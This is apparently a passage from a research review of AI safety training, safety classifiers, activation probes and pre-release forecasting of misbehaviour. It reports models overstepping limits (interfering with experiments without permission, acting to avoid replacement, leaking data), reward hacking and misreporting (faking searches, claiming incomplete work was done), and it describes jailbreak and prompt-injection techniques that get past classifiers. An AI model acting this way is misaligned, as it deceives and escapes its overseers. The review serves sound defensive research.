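Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) if its training environments reward it. They also note that their honeypots cover specific scenarios and their broader assessment covers a finite set of failures, so a score of 0% does not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They add that most experiments used Sonnet- and Haiku-sized models, and that other companies' models may respond differently.

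Later tests found other failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory and asked them to continue an experiment the models had objected to. Five Claude models, from Opus 4.5 onwards, interfered without permission in between 2 and 13 of 20 runs, although they told the team what they had done. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on all five. The researchers were searching for failures, so these rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, but they show that models with near-zero blackmail rates could still take other unauthorised actions.

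### The same fine-tuning with different documents

Demonstrations fit more than one rule, and documents can help settle which one a model should learn. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with a deliberately trivial example. They wanted a model to learn a general value from conversations that only express preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese.

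They wrote a specification for each of the two values and generated documents that discuss them. Two copies of the same base model, Llama 3.1-8B, were each trained on one set of documents and then fine-tuned on the same cheese conversations. The first copy then preferred affordable options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American views on economic and cultural questions. Inspecting the fine-tuning data could not have revealed this difference, because both copies were given the same data.

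Li and colleagues call the method "model spec midtraining". A model spec is a statement of intended behaviour, like Anthropic's constitution, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They also tested the method on agents that discover they may be replaced and can take harmful actions to prevent it, although the fine-tuning data contained only single-turn conversations without tools.

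| | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are average rates of misaligned behaviour. Documents alone reduced this behaviour much less than documents and fine-tuning combined. But when Li and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning conversations to 80,000, Qwen3-32B reached a rate near zero with or without the documents, as long as the conversations included written reasoning. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed, although a test on which both methods score near zero can't show whether one is still better.

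The spec for this experiment explained why a model should not fear being shut down and why it should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. The scenarios differ from the fine-tuning conversations, but they test the same motives that the documents address, so a spec on another subject might not have helped.

The researchers then compared three specs with the same five rules. Explaining the values behind the rules and adding more detailed rules both reduced misaligned behaviour. Explanations did more to prevent a model from reinterpreting its rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

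### Results from other teams

Kutasov also worked on model spec midtraining, so the two Anthropic studies are not independent. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted both methods to its own model, Gemini 3 Flash, starting from a short list of desirable traits. A larger Gemini model wrote and revised the training data. The team fine-tuned Flash on single conversations about difficult advice, then tested it on four other kinds of tasks. In one, it acted as a therapist for a client with delusions. In another, an auditing model spent five turns trying to make it act against one of the traits.

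Fine-tuning produced mild to significant improvements on all four tasks, with little loss of general ability. This is the best independent support for the finding that model-written advice can change behaviour in agents and long conversations. Midtraining on documents helped on most of the tasks but took many weeks to get right, and early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. Some early models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. A model's ability to recall a spec is therefore poor evidence on its own of how it will behave, even though Anthropic found that the two were correlated.

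In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and made about 1% of the training text stories, articles and other documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents reduced misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions about such situations from 45% to 9%. On average, about 2,800 of the documents described scenarios similar to each question's, so the questions closely resembled the generated text. But the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on other questions for which the team generated no documents. After all models received the same fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates on the first set of questions were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

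OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a more capable model, similar to its o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then had extensive reasoning training on mathematics, code and questions. On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences. On most chat tests, the two versions trained on the documents performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests with agents, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

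If documents about bad behaviour help as much as documents about good behaviour, the model is probably not imitating the AIs they describe. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make the subject of alignment more prominent, which could help a model learn good behaviour from later training. The experiment doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's results, because it used no documents about a model's own spec and, by design, no safety training afterwards. Li and colleagues found that documents worked best when combined with conversations. The experiment does show that success on multiple-choice questions close to the documents' subject matter is weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent.

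The timing of the documents may matter too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections on values to about 10% of their pretraining documents. In models with 3 billion parameters, reflections included from the start of pretraining led to better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but the same reflections added at the end did not. The gap was about 19 percentage points, compared with 4 points in a smaller model trained on less data. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

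Tice and colleagues found instead that adding documents only in the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit. Their documents described the kinds of choices their questions tested, while Minder and colleagues tested on dilemmas that their reflections never targeted. That could explain the disagreement, but the two studies also used different models, documents and later training.

### What later training can undo

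Developers usually train models further after safety training, and they also update models after release. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used generated documents to teach an 8-billion-parameter model compassion towards animals. The model scored 77% on the paper's test, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison favoured the document-trained model, which was trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion, while the other was trained on about 0.19 million.

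Anthropic's corpus may have had a lasting effect because it was much larger, at over 300 million tokens, and because the RL that followed supported its message. Minder and colleagues found an intermediate result when they continued training on chemistry texts. Value alignment weakened in all their models, but those with early reflections remained more aligned than the rest. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples restored most of the lost alignment in all the models.

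Training that rewards the opposite behaviour is a harder test. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents, conversations and RL to teach an open model, gpt-oss-20b, a constitution with five rules. The model almost completely adopted the constitution's arbitrary preferences, such as a preference for American companies. But its behaviour on the agentic misalignment test did not improve, and it became somewhat worse with two of the three versions of the constitution.

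The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to these requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models trained on the constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and roughly matched the original after 120. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule. In a separate experiment, models learned to cheat on coding tasks despite a rule against it.

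The constitution did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. After the same training, the original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference, which conflicts with Li and colleagues' result. However, the reasons in this experiment derived the other rules from loyalty to America, which is an odd basis for a rule against harm. The experiment also used only one training run per constitution, on one model of modest size.

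The result confirms a limit that Kutasov and colleagues had stated, that a safety corpus can't make up for rewards that favour misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives further evidence. About 56,000 generated documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but they failed to keep a model that learned to hack from becoming misaligned more generally.

### Shortcuts in generated safety data

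A model can also fail because the corpus contains a pattern that is easier to learn than the intended one. Conversations generated by a single procedure often share such patterns. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Every example was reasonable, but they all showed the model asking, so it learned to ask even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

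To catch such problems before training, the team has a language model read batches of examples and list recurring features. It then merges the lists and counts how often each feature occurs in a larger sample. In one corpus, many answers opened by validating the user's feelings. Removing these examples reduced the share of the trained model's answers that opened this way from 26% to 20%, but barely changed its tendency to confirm a client's delusions. A model can therefore learn a habit from its corpus that doesn't show up in a safety score.

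Shortcuts can do more harm when training compares good answers with bad ones. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each prompt comes with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss for one pair is

−ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) ), where m = β [ ln( π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) ) − ln( π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ) ].

Here π(y) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that it gave y before this training, and β is a constant. The loss is 0.69 at the start, when m is 0, and falls to 0.007 once training has raised m to 5. Any feature that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones can raise m, even if it is unrelated to safety.

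Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared sources for pairs of preferred and rejected answers to 10,000 safety prompts, using six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were safest when trained on their own answers, with a separate reward model choosing the best and worst. They were least safe when the preferred answers came from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, and the rejected answers were their own. With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, yet jailbreaks still often worked. The source of the pairs made almost no difference on general benchmarks, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

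A simple linear classifier could easily tell GPT-4o's answers from the models' own. This is a variant of the earlier discriminator test, with preferred and rejected answers instead of real and generated ones. When the classifier succeeds too easily, the model may be learning whose style to copy. Wrong labels may also have contributed, because in the simplest pairings nobody checked that the stronger model's answer was safer. But when a reward model chose from a pool of several models' answers, the results were still worse than with the model's own answers. Gemini 3 Flash learned well from a larger model's conversations in ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the problem comes from contrasting two sources.

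Models can also learn a shortcut from refusal training. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests with a short apology and other requests normally. Even 800 harmful examples were enough for it to refuse most direct harmful requests. It refused much less often when an attacker put the request in the past tense, in a cipher or in a persuasive story. Blunt wording was strongly linked to refusal in the training data, and the model had apparently learned to respond to the wording more than to the harm.

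The team explains this with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, treating direct requests as the source distribution and jailbreaks as the target. In a plot of the model's internal activations, direct harmful requests were separate from harmless ones, but jailbreaks were mixed in with the harmless ones. The plot illustrates a large divergence between the two distributions, but it doesn't give a numerical limit on the error, and λ remains unknown.

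They also argue that the model already had the knowledge it needed. When they took the best of 128 sampled answers to each attack, the attacks' success rate fell by an average of 60%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that refuses by chance only 3% of the time has a 98% chance of refusing at least once in 128 independent tries. As a remedy, they trained the model on generated answers that reason about the request before refusing, which substantially improved its resistance to the new attacks. This result agrees with Anthropic's finding that an answer's reasoning can matter more than its final decision.

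Filtering by the final decision can also leave harmful patterns in the data. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on generated transcripts of agents in conflict, which included acts such as terminating another agent's process. On other tasks, the model's rate of leaking confidential information rose from 4.6% to 24.9%. Dixit concludes that removing harmful actions is not enough, because tendencies of the model that wrote the transcripts can remain in the rest of the text. A developer who filters this way therefore still has to test the trained model on tasks outside the corpus. The same kinds of shortcut can affect the classifiers that developers use to block harmful requests and answers.

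## Safety classifiers trained on model-written examples

Models still answer some harmful requests after safety training, so developers also run separate classifiers that check each conversation and can block it or pass it to a reviewer. A language model usually writes much of the training data for these classifiers, so their error rates may change on real users' conversations.

### Why developers generate the examples

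Real examples of harm are scarce. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that safety training makes them scarcer, because a safer model gives fewer harmful answers for a detector to learn from. There may be no recorded examples of a new danger.

A safe model also tends to refuse to write harmful examples. Developers can get around this by using a version of the model without safety training, or by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push its answers towards a chosen fault. Deshpande and colleagues tried steering for four faults, including toxicity and sycophancy. They replaced the faulty answers in existing training sets with steered ones and trained detectors on the result. For three of the four faults, the best steered data produced a better detector than data from prompting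 alone.

However, only 41 of the 136 steering settings beat prompting. Stronger steering made the fault more obvious but the answers less varied, and a detector trained on many similar insults may miss a different one. Deshpande and colleagues suggest choosing the setting with the highest harmonic mean of three scores: how obvious the fault is, how coherent the text is and how varied the answers are.

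### The two rates that must hold in use

The miss rate is the share of harmful conversations that a classifier lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% catches 95 of the harmful ones and flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are harmful, so a classifier that blocks conversations automatically needs a very low false-alarm rate.

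Many studies instead report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. A high AUROC doesn't determine the detection rate or the false-alarm rate at a given threshold. If 5% of harmless conversations score above every harmful one, and the other 95% score below every harmful one, AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% catches no harmful conversations.

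*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a similar case. The detectors were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, used here to predict whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in the data it was reading. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed. Two other detectors, with thresholds meant to allow 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of tasks.

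A false-alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per run or per task. Gao ran each task ten times and counted a task as a false alarm if the detector flagged any of its harmless runs. If runs were independent, a detector that flags 5% of harmless runs would flag at least one of ten with probability 40%. To set a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks, and repeated runs of one task don't count as additional tasks.

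### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind, meant to stop Claude from helping to make weapons capable of mass harm. The training data come from written rules:

1. The developers write a constitution, in this case a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.
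2. A model without safety training writes requests on all these subjects, with harmless and harmful answers.
3. A second model removes examples in which the first one refused by accident.
4. Software translates and paraphrases the examples, and a model writes imitations of known jailbreaks.
5. The developers add harmless conversations from contractors and fine-tune two language models on the whole set. One classifies the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

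If a new danger emerges, the developers can change the rules and generate a new training set.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% interval about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody obtained answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed.

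A later version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons, had far fewer false alarms. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. This is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The guarded model refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

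The two results on harm can't be combined, because people attacked the prototype, while the 95% was measured on the later version. The 95% also comes from a generated distribution of attempts, which Anthropic's team composed from known techniques and text transformations, all aimed at ten questions. The test included techniques absent from the training data, which makes it harder, but real attackers may choose techniques that the team did not think of.

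Sharma and colleagues also rebuilt the prototype's classifiers with the improved methods. The new version flagged about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and resisted a sample of the testers' old attacks better than the prototype had. But the testers had aimed those attacks at the prototype, and people attacking the new version directly might have found others that worked.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found weaknesses in the earlier system. The new system has two stages. A probe scores Claude's activations throughout every conversation, with almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses.

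The training data are still largely model-generated, but the team set thresholds on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with chatbots, aiming to refuse 0.1% of them. The final system then ran for a month on the production traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagging 0.05% of it without blocking anything.

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the effect of the new design. The older design flagged only 0.073% of production traffic when the team rebuilt it and set its thresholds on WildChat too. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from other changes, probably including the choice of thresholds.

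| System | Test queries | Serious weaknesses found | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the usual detail. No attack got it to answer all eight. The rate of serious weaknesses per query was about a quarter of the older design's, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time, even if every query were an independent trial.

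### Why misses are harder to measure than false alarms

Ordinary users don't write their messages to trigger the classifier, so false alarms come from a distribution that stays fixed, at least for a while. A developer can run the classifier silently on real traffic and count the flags, which gives an upper limit on false alarms without any labels. If the classifier flags 0.05% of all conversations, at most 0.05% of all conversations are false alarms. A month of traffic makes this figure very precise, but it is an average, and the rate can be much higher for some groups, such as chemistry students.

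Attackers choose their messages with the classifier in mind, so the distribution of their attempts depends on the classifier. The miss rate is the probability that the classifier fails to flag an attempt drawn from that distribution. When a developer blocks one kind of attack, attackers drop it and try others, so a miss rate measured on last month's attempts may be a poor estimate of next month's. The confidence bounds for real samples therefore don't apply either.

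An attacker also needs only one success. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes how Reflection AI tested a probe for its model Beam on 15,507 recorded attacks by an automated agent, aimed at 88 harmful behaviours. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attacks succeeded. With it, 0.56% would have succeeded unnoticed. But for 16 of the 88 behaviours (18%), at least one successful attack would still have gone unnoticed. The agent had no feedback from the probe, so these figures don't measure what it could have achieved by adapting.

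The developer benefits when an attacker needs many answers to succeed. If each answer has a 60% chance of getting through and the outcomes are independent, ten necessary answers all get through only 0.6% of the time. Anthropic's testers looked for universal jailbreaks because these are dangerous: a single strategy works on most of the questions, so the outcomes are no longer independent.

Hours of testing are therefore evidence of how much effort an attack took for particular people with particular rewards, but they can't be turned into a probability that the next attacker will fail. Cunningham and colleagues report that, for an intermediate version of their system, no participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks after substantial effort.

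### Probes tested on real and unfamiliar data

Probes need little extra compute because they reuse calculations the model has already made. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote all the training examples. Its first examples relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write messages about them in various tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "trivial".

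The probes transferred well by AUROC, with the best one averaging more than 0.95 on the development sets, which came mostly from human-written text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations in the test sets, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. GPT-4o labelled the test examples too, and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones, so real traffic may be harder still.

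McKenzie and colleagues then added real examples from the collections they tested on, and as few as 32 improved the probes. The generated examples remained useful even alongside 256 real ones, so a developer who obtains a few real examples has reason to keep the generated ones.

Google DeepMind found larger failures when it developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of these probes on several kinds of input that differed from the training data. The table compares a simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, the probe the team selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

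| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: attacks disguised by a model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms: ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

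The averaging probe fails on long prompts because a 100-token request is only about 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average. The selected probe instead takes the highest score over short windows. Another architecture missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts when trained on short prompts, but only 1.3% when its training included long ones. Including long prompts made training cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

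They chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as misses, because attacks are rare. They also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which decided only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, although the error margins were wide. None of their techniques significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapt.

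Alfano and colleagues isolated the effect of the training data's source. They trained one probe only on transcripts from their own generation system, and another on a mixture of about the same size that also included transcripts from deployment and outside vendors. The scores below are a form of AUROC that counts only false-alarm rates up to 10%, scaled so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Tested on generated transcripts | Tested on deployment and vendor transcripts |
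|---|---|---|
| Generated only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixture | 0.930 | 0.836 |

A developer who tested the first probe only on new transcripts from the same generator would have thought it slightly better than the second. A language model labelled all the transcripts, so the comparison doesn't show how well either probe would match human labels.

Even after training on the full mixed set, the probe performed differently on different sources at the same threshold. The team chose that threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a mixed validation set. On generated test transcripts, the probe caught 97.8% of harmful ones and flagged 2.5% of harmless ones. On transcripts from deployment, it caught 92.5% and flagged 6.9%. In a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, it flagged 0.56%.

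### A detector that failed to transfer to agents

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. The detector Attention Tracker measures how much of the model's attention falls on the user's instructions and how much on the data, and raises an alarm when the share on the instructions drops. Its developers chose which parts of the model to monitor using examples written by GPT-4, and reported that this choice also worked on other data.

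*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested that claim with five language models. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.97 on deepset, a benchmark of short texts. On AgentDojo, in which agents use tools in simulated workplaces, it averaged 0.57, barely better than guessing. On two other benchmarks with agents or emails, it was 0.72 and 0.89. AgentDojo's tool outputs are much longer than deepset's texts, and the attention shares for its harmless and malicious inputs largely overlapped.

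Kawasaki and Lee built a classifier that learns how much weight to give each part of the model's attention. It averaged 0.62 on AgentDojo when trained on the GPT-4 examples and 0.94 when trained on examples from AgentDojo. Retraining Attention Tracker on the AgentDojo examples raised its average only to 0.62. Better transfer thus required both relevant examples and a method that could use them. The AgentDojo data contained only 51 examples for training and testing combined, so the exact figures are uncertain.

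### How many generated examples a probe needs

These failures are a reason to generate more kinds of examples, but a developer also has to decide how many of each kind to generate. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied this for probes that recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Four language models wrote the training examples. Each probe was trained on 10 to 590 of them and tested on conversations from fourteen separate evaluation sets.

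The table gives AUROC, averaged over the four generators, for probes on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The prompts to the generators described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets.

| Training examples | 10 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful replies | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Following instructions | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

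High-stakes probes gain little after 80 examples and level off by 170 at the latest. Instruction probes need at least 350, and with two of the four generators they are still improving at 590.

The explanation is not that each kind of instruction failure is much harder to learn. Checkervarty measured how many examples a probe needs to make half of its eventual improvement on one kind of conversation. The median was 7 for high-stakes situations and 11 for instructions when all the examples were of that kind, but 8 and 117 when the examples were a mixture of all kinds.

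Training a probe on one kind of high-stakes conversation can help it detect others. For example, training on medical notes helps a probe detect risky requests to a chatbot. Instruction failures have less in common. They include refusing unnecessarily, contradicting a document the user supplied, and answering the previous question again. Training a probe on unnecessary refusals does little to help it detect repeated answers to the previous question.

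Adding more generated examples doesn't always close the gap with real data. Probes trained on real examples of the right kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00, while probes trained on generated examples of the same kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. The generated conversations evidently lacked some feature of the real ones.

How examples are generated may also matter more for some tasks than for others. Checkervarty cites a 2026 study by Kirch and colleagues, which found that the effect of the generation method varies greatly between behaviours and is greatest for those that depend more on a response's intent than on its wording.

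### A transfer test that needs no real traffic

A builder can estimate how far one kind of example stands in for another before seeing any real conversations:

1. List the K kinds of conversation that the detector should handle.
2. Generate harmful and harmless examples of each kind, and record the kind of every example.
3. Train a probe on one kind only and measure its AUROC on the others. Repeat this for each kind and take the median, T.
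4. Estimate how many times more examples a mixed set needs than a set of a single kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

When T is 1, any kind can fully substitute for the others, and R is 1. R rises linearly to K as T falls to 0.5, where a probe trained on one kind does no better than chance on the rest.

For high-stakes situations, T was 0.98 and K was 4, so R is about 1.1. For instructions, T was 0.80 and K was 6, so R is 3.0. The test puts the two tasks in the right order, but it underestimates the value for instructions, where the measured median was 6.3. Across all three tasks, the formula came within a factor of two of the measured value for eight of the thirteen kinds with usable generated data.

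Generated examples probably make the test too optimistic. When Checkervarty repeated it with real conversations, T fell from 0.98 to 0.87 for high-stakes situations, from 0.86 to 0.75 for harmful replies and from 0.80 to 0.59 for instructions. Different kinds of real conversation evidently have less in common than the generated versions do. A cautious builder would generate several times as many examples as the formula gives. They would also check whether the probe is still improving, because the ranking is based on only three tasks.

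The test also can't detect a kind that is missing from the list. When the prompts for instruction examples gave a general definition without describing the six kinds, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.71 with 590 examples, the same as with 80 examples from the detailed prompts.

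## Comparing safety test results with real use

A language model may misbehave more or less often in honeypot tests than with real users. To find out how the two rates are related, a developer can forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur after release, then count how often it occurs in real traffic.

### Replaying real conversations before release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI makes such forecasts from the conversations people had with an earlier model:

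1. Sample recent conversations at random and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have a language model search these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any it finds to the list of known ones.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader, another language model that decides whether an answer shows a given misbehaviour. The rates it finds are the forecasts.
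5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real traffic.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It made 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three models. The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate.

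The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. A harder test is to compare the replay with the simple guess that each rate will stay the same. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, though it had updated its method after that model's release. The replay beat the simple guess in only 11 of 20 categories, and a preregistered test found no overall advantage. It was more accurate than the guess in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The replay is therefore most useful for categories whose rates change substantially, but a developer learns which ones those are only after release.

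The replay predicted changes much better than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts selected because earlier models answered them badly. Of the 13 large changes that both methods could forecast, the replay got the direction right for 12 and the challenging prompts for 7, about the number expected by chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic.

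The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Suppose a replay finds 2 failures per 100,000 answers on the old model's conversations and 3 on the new model's, while real traffic contains 30. The change in conversations then accounts for a factor of 1.5, and technical differences between the replay and the live service, such as tools that respond differently, account for the remaining factor of 10. For GPT-5.4, these differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

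The live service is harder to reproduce for agents, because their tools read and change files, databases and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. When the second model had only basic information, a discriminator mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of pairs, where 50% is guessing. This rose to 49.5% when the second model could also consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and a record of past tool responses, among other aids. As with images, this shows only that one discriminator failed to tell the real and simulated continuations apart.

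OpenAI used a simulation of this kind before releasing GPT-6 Astra. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence about coding agents than invented dilemmas would be, but OpenAI's employees may give their agents different work than outside customers do.

### Forecasts from public conversations

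People outside a company rarely have access to its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether they could use the WildChat collection instead. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users agreed to the release of their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT models.

Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and had each of five recent OpenAI models write a new final answer. A grader checked the answers for 19 kinds of failure, 11 involving disallowed content and 8 involving misalignment, such as lying about the use of a tool. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the results with estimates from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

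For three of the models, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 3 on average, although the conversations were two to three years old. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 answers therefore means the real rate is probably between 1 and 110. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not for an outside evaluator to certify a limit. In Williams and colleagues' version of the comparison, forecasts from recent private conversations had an average error factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for WildChat.

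WildChat also reproduced failures that its own conversations could not have contained, such as calculator hacking, which GPT-5.1 had learned in training and did about as often on WildChat as in real use. Within each category, the correlation between the five models' rankings on WildChat and in real use averaged 0.57. When the grader could not read the models' reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see, the average error factor for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, though it rose much more for one category, hiding uncertainty from the user.

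The forecasts were worst for the six categories most closely related to agents:

- misrepresenting whether work was complete
- promising to do work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. This figure must come from a different calculation than the average of 3.6, since six of the eight misalignment categories are on the list and no error factor can be below 1. Larger errors in these categories are still plausible, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. The real rates came from ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show how well WildChat would predict failures in OpenAI's coding product, where agents are more common.

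The same grader produced both the forecast and the rate measured in real use. If it misses a certain kind of deception, both rates can be too low and still agree.

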